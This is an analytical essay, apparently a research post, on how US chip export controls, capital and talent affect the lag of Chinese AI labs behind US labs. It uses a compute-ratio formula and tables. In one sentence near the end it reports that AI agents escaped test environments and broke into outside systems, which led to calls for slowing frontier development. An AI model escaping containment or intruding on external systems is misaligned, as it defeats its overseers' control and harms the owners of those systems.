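Moonshot ran short of chips within three days of announcing Kimi K3. On 19 July 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had nearly reached its capacity (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Existing subscribers kept their access, but many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Moonshot had reopened subscriptions by late August.

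Z.ai had a similar problem when it released GLM-5 in February. Cheng reports in *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3* that some subscribers reached usage limits at peak hours. Li and Cash of Reuters reported that month that Z.ai was raising the price of its coding subscription by at least 30 percent for new customers. AlgeriaTech (2026) reports that Z.ai raised the price of its newest model by another 8 to 17 percent in April, and that Alibaba and Baidu had also raised prices for AI computing.

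A shortage of compute would produce these signs, but each has another possible cause. A popular launch can overwhelm any company, and building enough capacity for a brief peak would be wasteful. Memory and chips became more expensive everywhere in 2026. Chinese companies had also been selling AI very cheaply to win customers and had to start earning money eventually.

US companies needed more compute too. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, was renting some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic could respond to rising demand by renting spare chips from a competitor, while a Chinese lab had to find chips it could import legally, rent abroad or buy from Huawei.

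Chinese labs' prices vary too much for a chip shortage alone to explain them. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported that in July, K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 and DeepSeek's V4 cost $0.87, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. A lab that was very short of chips would be unlikely to charge as little as DeepSeek, since low prices encourage people to use more computing power. DeepSeek may charge so little because V4 needs few chips per user, or because its founder has little interest in consumers and most of them use other products.

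The evidence of delayed models is more recent. Z.ai and Moonshot both linked delays to the November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad, but both want Washington to grant licences, which gives them a reason to blame the limits.

### Whether labs leave chips unbought

Moonshot had plenty of money when it ran out of capacity. Cheng reports that it held more than 10 billion yuan, or $1.5 billion, at the end of 2025 and raised about $3 billion from January to May 2026. In July it raised another $3.5 billion after seeking $1 billion to $2 billion, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August IFR reports*. These sums total about $8 billion, without subtracting what Moonshot spent.

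Moonshot may have planned badly. Servers take months to order and install, so money that arrived in July could not have helped with a launch that month. But Chinese buyers generally seem to buy most of the chips they can get. Huawei's 910C had sold out by August. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese report that large technology companies were increasingly buying restricted B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries. The biggest known stock of unused chips, the H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong, was there because Beijing would not let them in.

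Huawei also decides how many chips each customer gets. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to the larger internet companies. Together, those 16,000 chips are as fast as about 8,000 H100s. Liang reportedly told investors that the larger companies needed the chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". When a supplier rations its chips, a lab with more money cannot simply buy more.

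Money was a tighter limit for some labs a year earlier. According to its listing prospectus, Z.ai had revenue of only about $63 million in the 12 months when it spent $216 million on research compute. It listed in January 2026, put the new money into research and computing, and had used more than 93 percent of the net proceeds by the end of June. It raised about $4 billion more in July and expects to spend it before 2027. DeepSeek, which had relied on its founder's hedge fund, raised its first money from outside investors in May 2026, a total of 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion).

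The Next Web's *Export controls went after China’s chips* argues that the controls restricted hardware but left Chinese labs free to raise capital. Moonshot was considering a Hong Kong listing of up to $5 billion, with Bank of America, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs among its advisers. In 2026, the best-known Chinese labs could raise several billion dollars each. Chips therefore probably limited them more than money did, given the size of the labs they were trying to build.

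### The spending gap if anyone could buy the chips

Liang told investors that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, even with all of its new funding. He put those models at about 800 billion active parameters, a figure that US labs have not confirmed. If DeepSeek trained one on 33 trillion tokens, as it did with V4 Pro, the run would take:

6 × 800 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

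An H100 running at 30 percent of its peak would need about 147 million hours for that. At the $2 an hour rent that DeepSeek assumed for V3, this would cost about $290 million, or 4 percent of the new funding. If a final run makes up 12 to 23 percent of research compute, the total including experiments would be between $1.3 billion and $2.4 billion, which DeepSeek could afford.

However, Moonshot's disputed contract put the rent for B300 servers in China at about 4.5 times the US level. At that multiple, the same project would cost between $5.7 billion and $11 billion, and Liang's remark would make sense. He may also have been thinking of a longer training run or the cost of serving such a model. Either way, whether DeepSeek lacks money or chips depends largely on what the chips cost in China.

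The gap in computing power between two labs can be split into two parts:

compute gap = spending gap × price gap

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. If Moonshot spent its entire $8 billion on compute in one year at American prices, OpenAI would have about six times as much compute. If Moonshot paid 4.5 times those prices, OpenAI would have 28 times as much. In this example, the difference in money accounts for slightly more of the gap than the difference in price.

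The real spending gap is wider, because Moonshot also has to pay its staff and will not spend all its money in a year. US spending is also growing fast. Cheng cites a forecast that Anthropic would spend about $19 billion on compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. That is more than Moonshot had raised that year.

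China's largest technology companies are richer than its start-ups, but they also invest less than their American counterparts. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $400 billion in 2025, an average of about $100 billion each. Not all of that went on AI, but the average is five or six times Alibaba's planned annual spending, close to the ratio between OpenAI and Moonshot.

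A company that cannot get the chips it wants has less reason to build data centres, so the controls may have caused part of this gap. If Chinese labs could buy Blackwell chips freely, investors might give them more money to buy them. But the gap would not close, because US labs also earn far more. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was just over $200 million in May 2026, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in two days.

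### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

The most detailed evidence on talent comes from two studies of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), published by Stanford University's Hoover Institution, examined the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. It traced the careers of 201, of whom 171 were working in China and only 15 in the United States. About a quarter had worked or studied in the United States, and 63 percent of those had stayed for just one year.

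Their update, published by the Hoover Institution (2026), added the papers on V3.2 and V4, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had worked and studied only in China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China.

The studies show that a lab can get close to the frontier with researchers who mostly trained at home. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from abroad. But experience abroad seems more common among the core researchers. Only 10 of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China, compared with just over half of the larger group. The 80 authors with US experience were also the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. However, many of the citations are to DeepSeek's own papers, so they are a poor measure of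 how good these people were before they joined.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then fails to keep them. Their sample cannot support that, because it is drawn from DeepSeek papers and so leaves out researchers who stayed in the United States to work at companies such as OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. MacroPolo's talent survey, based on papers accepted at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, supports this. It found that 47 percent of leading AI researchers had earned their undergraduate degrees in China but only 28 percent worked there, while 42 percent worked in the United States.

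Higher pay is one reason for researchers to stay at American labs. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for living costs, pay at the American labs is about twice as high.

The Chinese government has tried to keep AI researchers in the country. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that it had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, and other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. The restrictions may prevent a few people from leaving, but they also cut researchers off from conversations with foreign colleagues and could discourage Chinese scientists abroad from returning.

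Industry opinion has become more confident about Chinese talent. Wang Qian, the founder of a Chinese AI company, said on state television that people used to ask whether China had enough talent to attempt such work. Most now accept that China is comparable to the United States in talent but still behind in computing power, he said, according to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. DeepSeek's record supports him, though a founder speaking on state television has reason to praise Chinese talent.

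### Whether extra chips produce better models

Talent does not appear to have been Moonshot's main limit, because its researchers evidently knew how to use more chips. Once the company had access to a reported 20,000 Nvidia chips, it trained K3 with several times the compute used for K2 and briefly came close to the frontier on coding and agent tasks. Better methods and possibly distillation also helped, so the case does not show how much the chips alone contributed.

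Comparisons within each country make talent look more important. ByteDance and Tencent each ordered far more Nvidia chips in 2024 than DeepSeek had, but DeepSeek produced the first Chinese model to match o1-preview. The larger companies also needed chips for their apps and cloud customers, so they could not use all of them for research. In the United States, xAI's Grok 3 was weaker than GPT-5 despite its much larger training run. Liang argued in 2024 that if more resources always led to more innovation, big companies would have monopolised it.

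A good team can therefore beat one with more chips, if the gap in chips is not too large. But team quality does not explain why every Chinese lab, even one as capable as DeepSeek, trails the best US labs. A national shortage of compute explains this better, since it affects all Chinese labs.

Talent may matter more for overtaking the frontier than for following it. Yao argues that Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown can be solved, such as the first stage of training, over open ones such as giving models long-term memory. If he is right, more chips would shorten the lag but might not let a Chinese lab make the next breakthrough. The labs with the most compute have made many of the main advances so far, but this does not show whether talent or compute mattered more, because those labs could both attract the best researchers and let them try more ideas.

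Liang also described a limit, data labelling, that fits none of these explanations neatly. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, he said in the questions and answers published as Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026). He called high-quality labelling too expensive for DeepSeek, but later or earlier in the session he also said that the real constraint was time, because US labs had started earlier. He expected Chinese labs to solve most of the problem within a year. If he was right about time, neither chips nor money would speed up labelling much, which contradicts his claim that every difference comes down to compute.

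### How chips, money and researchers affect one another

Researchers learn largely by running experiments, so a shortage of compute can become a shortage of talent. DeepSeek tries to leave its staff at least half their time for their own projects, but they can pursue these only when chips are available. A researcher who wants to test an idea on thousands of chips has a good reason besides salary to prefer OpenAI. Conversely, a lab with better researchers has fewer failed runs, which leaves more chips for other work.

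Liang said that some exploratory research needs ideas but hardly any chips. That may be true in the early stages, but a lab still has to test an idea on a large model. He also expects the general shortage of AI talent to pass within two or three years as universities and companies train more people, which is less time than it takes to build chip factories.

Labs also need compute to earn money. When Moonshot turned subscribers away, it lost revenue that could have paid for more chips, and its rivals gained customers. US labs earn more because they can serve more people, and that revenue attracts more investment. A limit on chips therefore also reduces a lab's budget, and the effect can grow from year to year.

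China also divides its chips among many companies. DeepSeek's 20,000 H-series equivalents are about 1 percent of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Liang complained that too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model, and he expected only three or four to survive. If the companies merged or shared their chips, the strongest Chinese lab could have many times more compute without importing anything. No lab could use the whole stock, because much of it consists of H20s and other chips that train models slowly, and the companies need many of the chips for their own products. But part of each lab's shortage comes from how China distributes its chips, which US export controls did not cause.

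## How long the lag would be without the controls

No country is a good stand-in for a China free to buy any chip. European labs can buy whatever Nvidia sells, yet Medium 3, which the French lab Mistral released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. DeepSeek's R1, released more than three months earlier, scored 139.3. Access to chips is evidently not enough to keep a lab near the frontier. But scaling01 notes that Europe has shown no serious interest in competing, so its labs are a poor guide to what Chinese labs would have done with the same access.

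Comparing China before and after October 2022 also doesn't show how long the lag would be without the controls. Some experts put the US lead at three years or more when the controls began (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*), and Epoch AI's scores lend this some support. GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, and the first Chinese model to beat it, DeepSeek-V2, came 26 months later. Chinese labs took 18 months to beat GPT-4 and seven to beat o1. China therefore caught up faster under the controls than before them, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023, and for most of that year Chinese labs could still buy H800s. Without the controls, the lag would probably still have shrunk, and it might have shrunk further.

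Without the controls, the compute gap would be smaller but would not disappear, because Chinese companies would still have bought fewer chips than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the compute shortage at Chinese labs to limited capital as well as to the controls.

### A formula for the lag

A simple model converts a shortage of compute into months. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) grows by a factor g each year, and that a follower always has 1/R of it. The frontier was at the follower's present level L years ago, when it had g^L times less effective compute than now. So g^L = R, and therefore:

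lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g

If the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year (g = 12), a lab with a fifth of that compute trails by ln 5 ÷ ln 12 = 0.65 years, or about eight months.

The right value of g is uncertain. The largest training runs have grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4, then two years old, with a sixth of its training compute, which suggests that methods improve at least 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives a g of 10.5, close to the 12 in the example. But the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs now grow at that rate, g is about 6, and the same shortfall costs more months:

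| Shortfall in effective compute (R) | Lag in months if g = 12 | Lag in months if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 20.1 |

Liang Wenfeng reportedly estimated that DeepSeek lags its US rivals by 12 to 18 months and has about a twentieth of their compute. That fits the last row well if g is 12.

Under this model, a lab with a constant tenfold compute disadvantage stays the same number of months behind, and the lag grows only if the disadvantage grows. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag of recent years to a compute gap between Chinese and US labs that has probably not changed much.

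The lag in months also shrinks when the frontier moves faster, even if the follower gets no closer in compute. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen 90 percent faster since April 2024. If that reflects faster growth in effective compute, ln g has also risen by 90 percent, and a given compute shortfall produces a lag about half as long as before. A lag of 14 months, the longest that Epoch AI measured, would fall to about seven. Some of the fall in the lag that people attribute to failed controls may come from this faster growth. Faster growth can't explain the whole fall, since much of the acceleration came from reasoning models, which R1 showed that a lab could copy cheaply.

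### What the formula predicts for real models

The table tests this with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It pairs each of four Chinese models with the leading OpenAI model of the time and predicts the lag using g = 12. The last column gives the observed lag as a range, measured from the first US model that scored higher and from the last US frontier model that scored lower.

| Chinese model | US model | Shortfall in training compute | Predicted lag (months) | Lag on Epoch AI's index (months) |
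|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | o1 | 10 | 11.1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | GPT-5 | 18 | 14.0 | 8.1 to 11.3 |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | GPT-5 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 5.3 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | GPT-5 | 16 | 13.3 | 6.7 to 7.4 |

All four did better than the formula predicts, and with g at 6 the mismatch would be larger. But the compute figures for o1, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative, and halving the estimate for a US model would cut the predicted lag by 3.3 months. The choice of US model matters even more. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 119 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, which would imply a lag of almost two years. Epoch AI thinks xAI used that compute inefficiently.

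Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind the frontier, the lag expected if Moonshot had a quarter of the frontier's effective compute. It had a sixteenth, so its compute went almost four times as far as expected. Distillation could account for most of that difference, since Epoch AI thinks it can make a lab's compute several times more effective.

Reproducing an advance is also easier than making it first. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. But Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

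Part of the mismatch may come from the tests. Open-weight models trail by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch AI's index includes many public ones. If Kimi K2 Thinking was really ten or 11 months behind, compute explains most of its lag. scaling01 noticed that Chinese labs' scores on the Artificial Analysis index began to rise faster than US labs' between August and October 2025. He listed distillation, training towards the index's well-known tests, and a lucky period for two fast-growing labs as possible causes.

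The formula fits some national figures better. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the US lead at six to nine months and US compute at roughly seven times China's. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year (g = 12), a sevenfold shortfall implies a lag of 9.4 months. A lag of only six months would require 49-fold growth a year.

### How many months the controls account for

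Since the lag depends on the logarithm of R, the formula separates the controls from China's other disadvantages:

months due to the controls = 12 × ln(R with controls ÷ R without controls) ÷ ln g

China's past purchases allow a rough guess at R without the controls. In early 2023 China accounted for about 19 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Since 2022, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. If China had taken 20 percent, other countries would have received less, because memory and packaging limited how many chips the world could make. If their shares had shrunk in proportion, the United States would have had 64 percent, and the ratio would have been 3.2 to 1. On these assumptions, the controls made the ratio 2.25 times larger.

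Prices suggest a larger effect. A US lab gets about 4.5 times as much compute per dollar as a lab paying the rental price in Moonshot's disputed contract, though one contract is weak evidence.

In 2024 the essayist Gwern argued, as an extreme case for the sake of argument, that the controls may have hurt but that removing them "would not change the big picture". His reasons were that advanced chips were cheap in Chinese wholesale markets and that the main problem was weak demand. Chinese demand has since grown enormously. For comparison, the first row of the table supposes that the controls increased the shortfall by only a fifth.

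| Basis | Increase in shortfall | Months if g = 12 | Months if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Chinese demand (illustrative) | 1.2-fold | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| China's former share of Nvidia's sales | 2.25-fold | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Rent in the disputed contract | 4.5-fold | 7.3 | 10.1 |

The last row cannot be right, because Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind, and subtracting 7.3 months would put Moonshot level with OpenAI on a fraction of OpenAI's budget. The subtraction fails because distillation and imitation already shorten the lag, and they help less as a lab nears the frontier and has less left to copy. The formula predicted a lag of 13.3 months for Kimi K2 Thinking, about twice the real one. If distillation and imitation halve the effect of any compute shortage, the controls account for two to four months of the lag instead of four to seven.

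A rough estimate is therefore that the controls added two to five months to China's lag in late 2025, and that Chinese labs would still have been two to five months behind without them. The controls had almost no effect on R1's final training run, because DeepSeek could buy the H800s for it legally. The effect was probably larger by late 2026, although the licensed H200s that arrived in August reduced it.

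### Published estimates and scenarios

Hardly anyone has published a figure for the effect of the existing controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) comes closest. It asserts that China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI if its access to US compute had not been limited, which implies a lag of zero. But it also states that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute, a problem that removing the controls would not have solved.

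Anthropic also describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US government closes the loopholes in the controls and disrupts distillation, and US labs secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese labs reach the frontier or pass it. Anthropic cites a study projecting that America will have about 11 times as much compute as China if the US tightens the rules. With g at 12, an elevenfold shortfall equals a lag of 11.6 months, just below the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require a 144-fold shortfall, or 36-fold if g is 6. Anthropic expects the lead to compound, because more compute lets a lab run more experiments and find better methods. That could widen the shortfall in effective compute well beyond elevenfold, but it would also speed up the frontier, so a given shortfall would equal fewer months of lag.

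Epoch AI is more cautious and considers the gap unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It thinks it is unclear whether the gap will widen or narrow after that.

Some forecasts of the lag have lengthened since the November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the controls and the crackdown on distillation could produce a lag of up to nine months. The formula gives a similar figure. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled and rented chips made up 53 percent of Chinese companies' compute. Losing all of them would multiply the shortfall by 2.1 and add 3.7 months to the lag, or about two months if other shortcuts again halve the effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind on Epoch AI's index, so the total lag would be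 eight to ten months.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers what happens if Washington trades the controls away in deals with Beijing and if it enforces them strictly. Rhodium expects a path between the two.

### The argument that the controls work, with a delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assumes that compute sets the pace of AI progress. When critics offered DeepSeek's R1 as a counterexample, he replied that DeepSeek had come close to US models seven to ten months older for much less money, and called this "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. That trend doesn't seem to explain all of DeepSeek's savings, though. Amodei's essay, reproduced in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, puts the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens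 of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 cost about a fifth as much, but methods that improve 2.5-fold a year would only have halved the cost in nine months.

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Washington can restrict chip exports but cannot stop China from training engineers, so chips could be the right target even if talent mattered just as much. One objection is that Washington has not controlled chips very well.

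Lennart Heim, writing for RAND in spring 2025, expected the controls to matter less for the best model than for how much AI each country could run. He predicted that China would probably match US models that year, while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute. The first part proved too generous to China, which ended the year about seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. The second part has held up better. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage in compute at nine to one. If China devoted half of its compute to research and a US lab matched that amount, he calculates, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else:

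(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

The formula for the lag leaves out how many copies of a model each country can run. If two countries have equally good models but one can run 17 times as many copies, that country has an advantage. The chip shortage limits how much AI China can use at home more than it limits the spread of Chinese models abroad, because foreign companies can run China's open-weight models on their own chips.

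### The argument that the controls build a rival

Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and pointed out that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50. His argument depends on Chinese customers buying from Huawei when they cannot buy from Nvidia. Huawei has so far met only part of that demand because its output is limited.

He also expects Huawei to use the money and the customers to improve, which is the stronger part of the argument. Anthropic answers that Beijing was subsidising chips years before the controls began, but that doesn't show that Huawei would have found as many customers without the controls.

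Finally, Huang assumes that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of access to restricted US chips as "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, American sales would help Chinese labs now but do little to keep China dependent later. He wanted the chips, though, so he had a reason to play down that worry.

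Huang's argument applies to bans on selling finished chips, but not to the limits on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, which reduce what Huawei can make. A government that accepted his whole argument could sell H200s to China and still block the machines.

### The argument that leaks made the controls useless

Some critics argue that the controls achieved little because Chinese labs obtained large numbers of restricted chips and stayed close to the frontier. Both premises are largely true. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the Biden administration introduced the controls, put the US lead at only about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

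But without the controls, the labs would have had still more chips, sooner and at lower prices, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The critics are right that the lag is weak evidence of how well an enforced ban would work, since Washington had not tried one before November 2026.

### The argument that a short-term lead becomes a long-term loss

Other people accept that the controls slow Chinese labs today but expect the controls to backfire in the 2030s. For that to happen, the extra chips that Chinese factories make because of the controls would have to exceed the foreign chips that the controls still keep out. For example, if China would otherwise import the equivalent of 5 million H100s in 2032, the controls would have to cause Chinese factories to make the equivalent of more than 5 million extra H100s that year. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei's output around 2030 doesn't show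 how much of that output the controls would have caused.

Scarcity could also have a lasting effect by making Chinese labs more efficient. If it made them 50 percent more efficient than they would otherwise have been, it would shorten their lag by about two months with g at 12, until US labs adopted the same methods.

How strong this argument is also depends on when AI becomes most important. Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028, and Epoch AI thinks labs with more compute will increasingly use their own models to speed up research. If they are right, a lead in 2027 could matter more than a loss in 2032. If progress slows and the competition lasts for decades, a mature Chinese chip industry matters more than a lead of a few months now.

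### Whether the lead would survive a US slowdown

In June 2026 Amodei listed chip export controls among policies that preserve options but "are not enough" to deal with the risks of AI. By September, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems, he, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk were calling for labs to "pace" the frontier, or develop AI more slowly than they could. A common objection is that China would catch up.

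Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that US labs could pause for a month without losing the lead. In a reply, StanislavKrym notes that K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April. A one-month pause would cut that six-month lead to five months.

A longer slowdown is harder to judge, because the measured lag reflects what Chinese labs can do while US labs are moving at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer proposed asking instead how large the gap would be if US labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training tasks bought from US suppliers,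 espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and the use of US models to speed up work.

The difference matters because the US-derived part might slow down too. Suppose that Chinese labs have a quarter of the frontier's effective compute, which puts them about seven months behind if g is 12, and that US labs slow to sixfold growth a year:

| Chinese growth in effective compute | Shortfall after one year | Shortfall after two years |
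|---|---|---|
| 12-fold a year | 2 | 1 (level) |
| 6-fold a year | 4 | 4 |
| 4-fold a year | 6 | 9 |

If Chinese labs could keep growing 12-fold on their own, they would catch up in two years. If their growth depended so heavily on the United States that it also fell to sixfold, they would never catch up, and their lag would lengthen to about nine months because the frontier would be moving more slowly. Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth.

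A US slowdown would affect each US-derived source of Chinese progress differently. Chinese labs could keep distilling existing US models, but only until they had learned most of what they could from them. They would also keep getting access to smuggled and rented chips unless Washington stopped it, and could use those chips to go beyond the US frontier. tilmanr and Schaeffer focus particularly on distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

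Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, not a lead of a few months in research. He estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. In his estimate, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. A US lab that capped its research at twice its rival's compute would still do research about 1.4 times as fast, and could use the rest of its compute for safety and security. He adds that slowing down might sacrifice little, since OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

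Parrack's argument depends on the export controls holding and on China's labs remaining divided, and he discusses the failure of either condition as an objection. A project that pooled all of China's compute could have matched a single US lab at the end of 2025. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also concludes that a slowdown is possible but recommends that Washington secure matching restraint from Beijing.

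Theft could end the US lead however fast US labs move. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts, and argues that a government could steal far more. Parrack agrees that the US lead is illusory if China can copy US models or methods overnight, and wants labs to use a slower pace to improve their security. A stolen model would erase the lag in months, but whoever stole it would still need chips to run it.
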